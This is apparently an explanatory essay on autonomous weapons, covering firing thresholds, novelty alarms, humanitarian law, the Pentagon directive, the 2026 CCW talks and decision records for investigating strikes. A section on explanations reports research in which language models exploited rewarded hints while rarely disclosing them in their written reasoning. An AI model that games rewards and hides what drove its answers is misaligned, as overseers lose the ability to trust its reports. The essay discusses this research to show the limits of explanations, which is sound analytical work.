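Engineers can express the choice between attacking and abstaining as a formula. Let p be the probability that the target is correct. A correct attack brings a gain of B, a wrong attack has a cost of C, and not firing has a cost of A. The expected value of attacking is pB − (1 − p)C, and the expected value of not firing is −A. Attacking is therefore better if

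pB − (1 − p)C > −A

which rearranges to

p > (C − A) / (B + C)

Suppose a wrong attack does 19 times as much harm as a correct attack does good, so B is 1 and C is 19. If holding fire does no harm, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. If holding fire does 9 units of harm, the threshold is 10/20, or 0.5. A weapon that estimates an 80 per cent chance that its target is correct should hold fire in the first case and attack in the second, even though its sensor readings are the same in both.

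The formula gives an absurd result when A is very high. If not firing costs 19, the threshold is zero, so the weapon should fire at almost anything. This happens because the formula charges the full cost of not firing even when there is no enemy, whereas a ship loses nothing by sparing an airliner. If the cost arises only when the target is real, the expected value of not firing is −pA, and the rule becomes

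p > C / (A + B + C)

The table compares the two versions, with B at 1 and C at 19.

| Cost of not firing (A) | Threshold if the cost always arises | Threshold if the cost arises only when the target is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 9 | 50% | 66% |
| 19 | 0% | 49% |

The second version describes missile defence better and is more cautious. The first suits a risk that exists whatever the target is, such as the enemy following a drone home and finding the people who launched it.

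### When the probability is wrong

Both versions depend on p, which is unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Engineers can check a recognition model by taking many vehicles that it rated 97 per cent likely to be tanks and counting how many were tanks. If 97 in 100 were, the model is well calibrated, but only for vehicles like those in the test.

Suppose that among unfamiliar vehicles with the same rating, only 70 in 100 are tanks. If q is the probability that the vehicle ahead is unfamiliar, the chance that it is a tank is

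0.97(1 − q) + 0.70q = 0.97 − 0.27q

With a threshold of 95 per cent, the weapon should attack only if q is below about 7 per cent. Whether an alarm raises q above that level depends on how common novel scenes are. Where they are rare, most alarms are false and q might be only 2 per cent, so the rule would still favour an attack. Where one scene in five is novel, an alarm could raise q to more than 80 per cent. The chance that the vehicle is a tank would then be about 75 per cent, and the weapon should hold fire.

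Nobody has the two numbers this calculation needs. To measure the 70 per cent, engineers would need a representative sample of the unfamiliar vehicles, and if they had one, they could have used it for training. To estimate q, they would need to know how often novel scenes will occur in a war that may not have started.

A cautious designer could have the weapon abstain after every alarm, whatever p is. That is a reasonable default for a drone over a city but a dangerous one for the ship's gun. The designer cannot always set one default per weapon, since an army might use the same drone over open sea one week and over a town the next. The returned bus may also raise no alarm, in which case the default would not apply.

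### What the law takes out of the calculation

Humanitarian law does not let a commander whose troops are about to be overrun simply set A very high so that the weapon attacks doubtful targets. The commander must still presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and Additional Protocol I sets a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The danger to the troops may be a good reason to attack an enemy tank quickly, but it is not evidence that a particular man beside the road is a fighter.

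Commanders weigh military advantage against the harm to civilians near a lawful target, but that advantage never makes the civilians themselves a lawful target.

The law does not set a numerical threshold for doubt, such as 95 per cent. According to the ICRC, somebody has to assess whether there are enough indicators to justify an attack under the conditions at the time. So an army could use the formula to require more certainty than the law does, or to decide whether a lawful attack is worthwhile, but a favourable result would not make a doubtful attack lawful.

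Commanders also cannot leave these duties to a good abstention mechanism. The ICRC argues that features such as automatic deactivation are not, on their own, all the feasible precautions. It adds that an autonomous weapon's speed is no excuse for failing to protect civilians if another weapon would have given people time to intervene. The point about speed matters much less for a ship under missile attack, which may have no slower weapon that works, than for a drone that searches for and attacks parked vehicles.

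### Limits set before launch

Commanders can also make unfamiliar situations rarer. This is the main idea in the ICRC's position paper (revised edition, December 2025). The ICRC argues that the law requires people to make judgements specific to the context. A person who launches an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly where and when. So that person has to assess every possible strike in advance, over the whole area and period, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits.

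Limiting the area and time in which a weapon operates reduces its chance of meeting an unforeseen situation. Suppose, as a simple case, that such situations arise at an average rate of one per 10 square kilometres per hour. A drone that searches 5 square kilometres for two hours has a 63 per cent chance of meeting at least one. If its operators confine it to 1 square kilometre for 12 minutes, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

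Limits on target type exclude objects whose status or appearance is likely to mislead the weapon. The ICRC compares a weapon that recognises the sound and shape of an enemy submarine with one that recognises utility trucks used by soldiers. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the first weapon, but civilians fleeing in similar trucks could easily trigger the second. The ICRC also wants armies to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and to limit the number of strikes. A limit on strikes would not prevent a drone from mistaking harvesters for tanks, but it would cap the number of harvesters the drone could destroy.

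Many armed forces already work this way. The ICRC reports that they typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians. It also reports that an operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. Mines are the major exception, and the harm they did to civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

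However, limits depend on forecasts, and an enemy can try to make those forecasts wrong. If a weapon attacks only tanks in empty countryside, the enemy may drive the tanks into a village. Limiting a weapon to military objects also does not protect tank crews who are trying to surrender. And the duty to allow for "reasonably foreseeable" changes seems to leave out the situations that nobody foresaw. But a commander can foresee that surprises will be common in a city, even without being able to list them, and that is a reason not to launch the weapon there.

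The ICRC thinks limits cannot make some autonomous weapons safe enough, and it wants a treaty to ban any whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It compares using such a weapon to firing blind. It is especially concerned about weapons that continue to learn after launch. A drone that revised its own description of a tank during its flight would probably fall under the ban, which would rule out some of the adaptation that researchers have demonstrated in simulations.

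The proposal is less clear about networks that stop learning before launch. The paper lists weapons "which incorporate machine learning" as likely examples of unpredictable ones. Taken literally, that includes a weapon whose fixed network has one narrow task, such as recognising a type of warship far out at sea. Engineers may be able to predict its behaviour quite well, so the ban would be easier to defend if it depended on test results in the intended conditions rather than on the technology.

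### The case against a ban

Nathan Wood, who studies military ethics at the Hamburg University of Technology, argues that critics misread the law. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), he points out that the principle of distinction governs attacks, not weapons. A bomb cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian, but dropping one on a military target can be lawful. A weapon that sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for tanks may likewise be lawful to use in a desert but not beside a building site.

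Wood also thinks critics have the wrong weapons in mind. Most autonomous weapons attack objects such as missiles, aircraft and armoured vehicles, and many of these have no civilian equivalent that looks or moves like them. He judges a weapon by whether it is predictable enough for a particular mission. A less predictable weapon has fewer lawful uses, but it may still have some.

Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and an office building next door. He assumes that the target is important enough that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A bomb would kill everybody inside. The alternative is a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. It would probably mistake a few mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, and kill three to five civilians. Wood concludes that a commander who had both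 would be legally required to choose the drone.

The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks a weapon must never make mistakes. It also shows why limits on where a weapon can go matter. Suppose 30 schoolchildren are visiting the command centre with hockey sticks, which nobody foresaw. The drone might shoot them all, but the bomb would have killed them too, so the drone can do no worse as long as it stays inside the command centre. If it could fly through a window into the office building, where a few dozen people work, it might kill many people whom the bomb would probably have spared. Wood specifies a drone confined to a small area, which is one of the limits the ICRC recommends.

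The two sides disagree more deeply about what counts as an attack. For Wood, the commander attacks the command centre, and everything the drone does afterwards is a process, like the flight of a shell, so a secretary's death is incidental harm. The ICRC acknowledges that opinions differ, but it counts each time the weapon selects and strikes a person or object as an attack, which begins when somebody activates the weapon. On that view, the drone's strike on the secretary is an attack on a civilian, and the commander expected it, so a lower death toll would not clearly make it lawful.

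Wood's reading leads to fewer deaths in this building. But it also places few legal limits on whom the drone selects inside a lawful target, provided that the total harm is not excessive and no better weapon is available. Whether the attack is lawful therefore depends heavily on the estimate of total harm, which is unreliable in unfamiliar situations. The commander can predict three to five deaths here only because somebody has tested the drone on mops and telephones.

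Wood and the ICRC also disagree about surrender. Wood argues that surrendering soldiers have to express their intention clearly, and that machines can recognise standard signs such as raised hands and weapons on the ground. The ICRC replies that there is no single agreed sign. Some states, including France, treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States, treat it as a request to talk. Wood's argument covers most surrenders that use standard signs, but not a soldier who kneels and holds up a bandage.

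According to Wood, what soldiers must notice depends on the information reasonably available to them. Infantry in a trench can hear a wounded man scream, while a pilot overhead cannot, and the law takes that difference into account. Applied carelessly, this standard would let an army reduce its duties by buying drones with poor cameras. The duty to choose weapons that minimise civilian harm partly prevents this, because a commander who has a better drone may have to use it.

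Wood suggests something close to an abstention rule for wars in which fighters wear no uniform. Soldiers in such wars often have to hold fire until a person takes part in the fighting, and a machine could do the same by checking whether the person is aiming a weapon at somebody. That rule would spare a boy carrying his father's rifle home. It would also fail to recognise lookouts and people who lay bombs as fighters, which Wood accepts as a consequence of a cautious policy.

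### The Pentagon's directive

US policy relies on testing and senior approval instead of a ban. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise this judgement by deciding where, when and how to use the weapon, so a person does not have to approve every target.

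Under the directive, developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. If the system changes later, for example through machine learning, they must test it again. They must also reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage.

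The directive includes a form of abstention. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other operating limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. The rule is sensible, and a weapon can easily check the time and usually its position. But an unfamiliar situation can arise within those limits. For example, the rule does not require a drone to stop if it finds the returned bus within the intended area and time.

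Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including human-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, where waiting is most dangerous. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive is a policy and not a law, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

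### The treaty talks

The CCW's group of governmental experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on rules that would apply to all CCW member states. In March 2026 the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*).

According to the ICRC's August working paper, the July draft prohibited the use of these weapons where people could not anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. It also required human judgement and control, listed specific measures to achieve this, and called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". A weapon that works only in the conditions its makers expected would do badly in such tests. But the negotiators had removed an earlier provision that limited targets to those that are military by nature, and the ICRC wanted them to restore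 it.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Its sources were three people familiar with the talks and documents it had reviewed, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

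The adopted text still refers to control and human judgement, but states do not agree on what that requires. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey holds that these references create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a commander could satisfy the text by setting good limits before launch, even if nobody could call the weapon back. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch criticises the report for not fully reflecting the progress made in the talks, but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

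States had the chance to begin those negotiations at a review conference in Geneva in November. Magnus Løvold, who supports a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) how the wording was weakened on the last night. By his account, the text still proposed at about two in the morning to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

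The conference gave the expert group a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but left open whether the instrument will be binding. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

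The group works by consensus, so any member can block a binding text in 2028, as Russia blocked the word "negotiate" in 2026. Until states agree on something stronger, existing humanitarian law applies, but each country decides for itself whether its weapons must hold fire after an alarm.

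## Records that people can interpret afterwards

When a weapon attacks the wrong thing in a foreseen situation, investigators can often work out why from its rules. For example, if a weapon set to attack radars on certain frequencies hits a weather station that transmits on one of them, the rule largely explains the error. The rules help much less when nobody foresaw the situation. If a drone searching for tanks destroys a combine harvester, the recognition model may have classified the harvester as a tank, the drone may have aimed at a real tank and missed, or its navigation may have failed. Any of these could happen under the same rules and leave much the same wreckage.

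To tell them apart, investigators need a decision record, meaning stored data that lets a person later establish what the weapon sensed, inferred and did, and why. The Vincennes's recorded data let investigators separate what the machine had measured from what the crew believed. They could do so partly because the ship survived, whereas an attack drone destroys itself.

### Four uses of a record

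Investigators of a possible crime mainly need to know what the commander and operator knew and intended at launch. The limits they set, the test results they had read and any warnings they had received are better evidence of this than the drone's last images, which the commander and operator may never have seen.

Assigning responsibility can mean deciding whether to prosecute someone, whether an army should discipline an officer, whether a state owes compensation, or whether a manufacturer broke a contract. The record therefore has to show who chose each setting. If it contains a threshold of 0.80 but not the name of the person who chose it, the operator and the manufacturer can blame each other.

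Engineers who want to correct the system need sensor data and scores from routine uses as well as disasters. If an alarm preceded a wrongful attack, they also need to know how often the same alarm preceded a correct one. Armies could collect this information in the assessments they already make after attacks. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers) describes a targeting process, based on US and NATO practice, that ends with an assessment of each attack. Armies record the results even when they plan no further attacks.

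The families of the dead want to know who launched the weapon, whether it hit what its operators intended, and why. They can't learn this from a file of scores, and they have little reason to trust a summary by the army that killed their relatives, so somebody independent has to read the record for them.

Using records to prevent accidents can conflict with using them to assign blame. If an army uses records to punish people, those people have a motive to switch off the recorder. Civil aviation deals with this by keeping accident investigations, which aim to prevent future crashes, separate from proceedings about blame. That separation is harder to maintain after a possible war crime, because the same record may be the only evidence.

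### What a usable record contains

| Item | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | What was in view, including things for which the software had no category |
| Software version and settings | Which rules were in force, and how to run them again |
| Limits set by the operator | Where, when and what people allowed the weapon to attack |
| Candidate targets and scores | What the weapon treated as a target, and how closely it matched |
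| Novelty alarms | Whether the software detected anything unfamiliar, and what the weapon did next |
| Rejected alternatives | Whether the weapon had another target, or could have held fire |
| Human inputs | Who set, approved or cancelled what |
| Times | In what order things happened, and whether anybody could have intervened |

The sensor data are the most important record of an unforeseen situation, because the software records nearly everything else in categories that people chose before launch. If the recognition model has no category for people, its list of candidates will contain no people, even if a crowd fills the picture. A short log of scores will therefore omit anything the rules did not cover.

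Storing the images is not a serious obstacle. One minute of video at 30 images a second is 1,800 images. At 100 kilobytes each, they take up 180 megabytes, so a 64-gigabyte memory card would hold almost six hours of video.

If the recorder stores the images, the software version and the settings, engineers can replay the decision by running the same software on the same images and checking that it gives the same scores. Replay is harder if the weapon keeps learning in flight, because its model will have changed between launch and attack. The recorder would then also have to store every change to the model.

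### A record of an invented strike

The table shows a possible record for an invented strike that resembles the one in Zaporizhzhia. The drone flies at 100 km/h.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 13:40:12 | Operator 17 sets the target class to propane tank, the threshold to 0.80 and the search area to 200 m around a gas station |
| 13:41:05 | Officer 4 approves the settings |
| 13:52:30 | Operator 17 launches the drone, with recognition model 4.2 |
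| 14:09:34.0 | The drone enters the search area |
| 14:09:35.8 | Candidates: A, propane tank, 0.93; B, propane tank, 0.84; C, propane tank, 0.10 |
| 14:09:35.9 | The software selects A and rejects B (lower score) and C (below threshold) |
| 14:09:36.2 | The planned path clears an apartment roof by 4 m, at an estimated height of 34 m |
| 14:09:37.3 | The image monitor raises a novelty alarm; the alarm setting is "record only" |
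| 14:09:40.0 | The software detects a wall 8 m ahead and commands a climb |
| 14:09:40.3 | Last entry |

This record would settle several questions that the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia left open. The drone selected a tank and did not aim at the people by the wall. It hit the building on the way to the tank, although the software had predicted that it would clear the roof. If the stored air-pressure readings show that the drone was at 28 m when the software estimated 34 m, the immediate cause was a navigation error. The software also detected something unfamiliar three seconds before impact, about 83 m from the wall, but took no action because somebody had set the alarm only to record.

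The entries do not show what was unfamiliar. The people, smoke or the low sun may have set off the alarm, and engineers would have to replay the images to find out. The model looked only for tanks, so the absence of people from the list of candidates is not evidence that none were in view. The entries also do not record why the alarm was set that way, whether Operator 17 knew that people sheltered beside the building, or whether the gas station was a military objective. Those answers are in people's memories, or in orders and intelligence reports that the drone never carried.

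### Logs, explanations and justifications

The table is a log, which lists events in order. An explanation connects those events to their causes, for example "the software chose A because it had the highest score of the objects above the threshold". A justification gives reasons why the attack was lawful and right. People easily confuse the three, especially when a manufacturer promises an "explainable" weapon.

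An attack can be fully explained and still be unjustified. Anyone can follow why the drone in the example chose the tank, but the tank's score of 0.93 for resemblance to a propane tank has no bearing on whether anyone was allowed to attack it.

Kwik and colleagues show what else a justification would need. They outline a hypothetical targeting system that combines learned recognition with explicit legal tests, partly so that people can see how it reaches a decision. For proportionality, the system compares the expected incidental harm to civilians (IH) with the expected military advantage (MA), and treats the attack as lawful if

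IH / MA ≤ p

where p is the limit beyond which the harm is excessive. Suppose the planners put the advantage at 10, the harm at 2 and p at 0.5. The ratio is 0.2, so the attack passes. If the planners had counted the people who usually shelter by the wall, the harm might have been 6 and the attack would have failed the test.

Kwik and colleagues do not say whether anyone could build such a system, and there is no agreed scale for either quantity. But a record of the three numbers, with the names of the people who chose them, would at least show a lawyer what to dispute. The record has to be made before the attack, because the law judges a commander by what it was reasonable to expect at the time, and an estimate written after the deaths have been counted is very weak evidence of that. Arkin's responsibility advisor, which made people accept responsibility before a mission, would have produced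 this kind of record.

### When an explanation misstates the cause

A recognition network gives a score without reasons. Engineers can add a tool that generates an explanation afterwards, such as a paragraph of text or a map highlighting the parts of an image that supposedly affected the score. The tool runs a separate calculation, so its explanation may not reflect how the network produced the score.

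Julius Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated the problem for images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, which destroyed everything it had learned, and generated the maps again. With some methods, the maps barely changed. Those maps mostly traced the outlines of objects, and would have looked just as convincing to an investigator whether or not the network had used the outlines.

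Language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning often omits something that changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length and detail did not indicate that a model had disclosed what influenced its answer.

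The researchers also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

Other results are more encouraging. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked pairs of questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse, and counted how often a model gave the same answer to both and argued for it each time. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13 per cent of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it on only 0.04 per cent when it reasoned at length. In August 2025 the evaluation group METR repeated the hint experiment with hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, and the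 reasoning nearly always revealed the hint.

Written reasoning is therefore most trustworthy when the model needs it to reach its answer. Target recognition fits this condition poorly because it takes a fraction of a second and needs no written steps. These experiments used models from 2025, and later models may do better or worse.

Investigators who have the stored images don't have to rely on a generated explanation. Suppose they run the images of a strike through the network again with the tank painted out, and the score for that spot falls only from 0.93 to 0.91. The network was evidently responding to something else, perhaps the white canopy over the pumps, so they can paint that out and repeat the test. This method is slow, but it tests what the network did, and it works on a small drone's software as well as on a language model.

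### From flight recorders to official principles

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the system's internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why a robot had caused an accident. They pointed out that the recorder is useful in aviation because investigators have the authority and skill to read it.

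Winfield also helped write IEEE 7001, a transparency standard that the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021. It treats transparency as owed to particular groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators, and sets out levels from 0 to 5 for each. For users, the lower levels involve manuals and training. At a higher level, a user can ask the system why it has just done something, and at a still higher level, what it would do in a situation the user describes. An operator could use this before launch to find out how a drone would treat, say, a fire engine lying on its side. But the standard is voluntary, and whoever applies it chooses which level to aim for.

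The US Defense Department made "traceable" one of its five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. Under this principle, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how people develop and use it, and others should be able to audit the methods, data sources and documentation. Under NATO's similar principle of "explainability and traceability", from October 2021, people should be able to understand and review AI applications. Both principles are mainly about how an organisation builds and checks a system, so an army could satisfy much of either by documenting its training data thoroughly and still launch a drone that records nothing in flight.

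### What the United Nations text requires

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) obliges states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may violate humanitarian law. It contains no duty to keep records and does not mention traceability, so investigators could have no records to examine. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that participants in a January consultation noticed that previously agreed language on traceability was missing.

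The word "traceable" came back in the July 2026 draft, which according to the ICRC required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Delegates then disagreed about what it meant. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, the British delegate says that "traceable" generally refers to being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. Britain would have kept the word if the text tied it to explainability, but preferred to mention only explainability.

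The British definition fairly describes how engineers use the word "traceability", but it is also a reason to keep the word. While a manufacturer can explain in general how its recognition model works without saving any records from a particular flight, reconstructing the logic behind one output requires a record of it. Mexico and Peru wanted traceability in the text.

States also argued about who should investigate, because "internal" mechanisms leave an army to examine itself. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", and Ukraine maintained that the duty to investigate does not fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. But according to a United Nations transcript from later that week, the chair told delegates that he had clarified the disputed technical terms and cut the paragraph on investigations to its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

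The chair summarised the final report a week after its adoption, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. By his account, it requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, and it includes measures on responsibility and accountability. He mentioned no duty to record individual attacks. Anticipated effects are those expected before launch, so a state could meet the requirement to understand them and still be unable to explain afterwards why the actual effects differed. The text is also not binding.

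Stop Killer Robots had asked for more in March. Its statement to the expert group, *Box IV* (2026), called for restoring traceability and explainability to the draft and making the measures in that part of the text legal requirements. Even then, each state would decide what a traceable weapon has to store. A treaty could specify this in a minimum list much like the one above.

### Lost, locked and withheld records

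An attack drone's memory is usually destroyed when it explodes. Aircraft recorders survive crashes inside armoured cases that weigh several kilograms, which is too heavy for a small drone. But part of a useful record exists before take-off. The software version, settings, limits and names can be kept on a computer at the launch site, away from the explosion. The in-flight record sometimes survives by luck, as the computer modules in Zaporizhzhia did.

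Jamming can stop a drone from sending its record home, but the most important part, a summary of the candidates, scores and alarms, is small. A 2-kilobyte summary takes 1.6 seconds to send over a slow link of 10 kilobits per second. The drone could send it before entering the jammed area, or pass it to another drone that is going home. However, transmitting can reveal the drone's position, and the last few seconds of the record may still be lost. An army that removes the antenna has decided to do without this summary, and an investigator can reasonably ask who decided that and why.

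Armies encrypt their equipment so that an enemy who recovers it learns nothing, but encryption also keeps everyone else out. Outside experts could read the Molniya's module only because its makers had left it unencrypted, and the makers will presumably not do that again. One remedy is to split the key between the army, a national court and an international body. Opening the record would require any two of the three parts, so the court and the international body could read it together without the army's consent.

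A state could also alter a record before showing it to anyone. To guard against this, it could deposit a digital fingerprint of the software and settings with an outside body before each launch. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. It doesn't reveal what the file contains. A matching fingerprint proves that the file is unchanged, but not that its contents were ever true. If a state deposits fingerprints for launches 1 to 500 and later produces 499 records, everyone can see which one is missing, but a launch for which it deposited no fingerprint would stay hidden.

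No technical measure can make a state disclose information it wants to keep secret. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said in September that nothing in the expert group's report should be read as requiring anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that the report places no responsibility on the companies that build these weapons and guard their commercial secrets. Investigators could manage without the source code if they could submit images to a sealed copy of the software and receive the scores it produces. That would protect most of the secrets, but it would still require the state's cooperation, and a state with something to hide has a strong reason to refuse.

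### Why a good record does not settle who is responsible

Suppose all of this works, and a court has the complete record of the invented strike. The court knows that Operator 17 chose the area, Officer 4 approved it, and an engineer had set the novelty alarm only to record. It still has to decide which of them, if any, broke the law.

Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examine states' responsibility for breaches of international law by their agents, including soldiers, and individuals' criminal responsibility for war crimes. An individual is criminally responsible, for example, if they use an autonomous weapon intending to attack protected people or knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin expect some features of these weapons, such as digital logs, to help investigators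 trace conduct back to particular people. But they also describe several obstacles to establishing responsibility, and better logs would remove only some of those obstacles.

States still disagree about what the law requires of people who develop and use these weapons. If a court does not know whether Officer 4 had a duty to ask who was sheltering near the gas station, it cannot establish a breach from a record that he never asked.

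Unpredictability makes intent difficult to prove. Nobody in the example meant to kill the people by the wall, and nobody knew the drone would hit it. The engineer may have known that alarms sometimes preceded errors and accepted the risk, which would be reckless. Bo and colleagues report that lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. They also report that failing to take precautions in an attack is not by itself an international crime. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore thinks a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted when their weapon kills unforeseeably and out of anyone's sight.

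The work is also spread over many people. The engineer may have left the alarm on "record only" because he assumed an operator would be watching, while the operator assumed the drone would abort by itself. Each person's assumption might have been reasonable. A record can show that the two did not match, but the law has no settled way to combine several small failures into one person's guilt. Holding the state responsible may be easier, since the engineer, the operator and the officer may all be its agents. Even then, Bo and colleagues note, a court would have to decide whether an unintended accident was a breach.

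The Vincennes case shows that a clear record does not necessarily lead to a finding of responsibility. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only where people have meaningful control over the weapon. This claim is too strong if it means control at every moment, because someone who launches a drone at a crowded street deserves blame even if nobody can call it back. The claim is more persuasive for situations that nobody could have foreseen, because a complete record may show that everyone involved acted reasonably even though people died.

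A record can still change who is responsible for the next attack. Before the invented strike, Officer 4 could honestly have said he did not know that the drone might miscalculate its height near tall buildings or that it would fail to respond to its own alarm. Once engineers have replayed the flight and sent him their findings, he can no longer say that. If he approves the same settings for an attack on another gas station, the court will have evidence that he knew about these faults.
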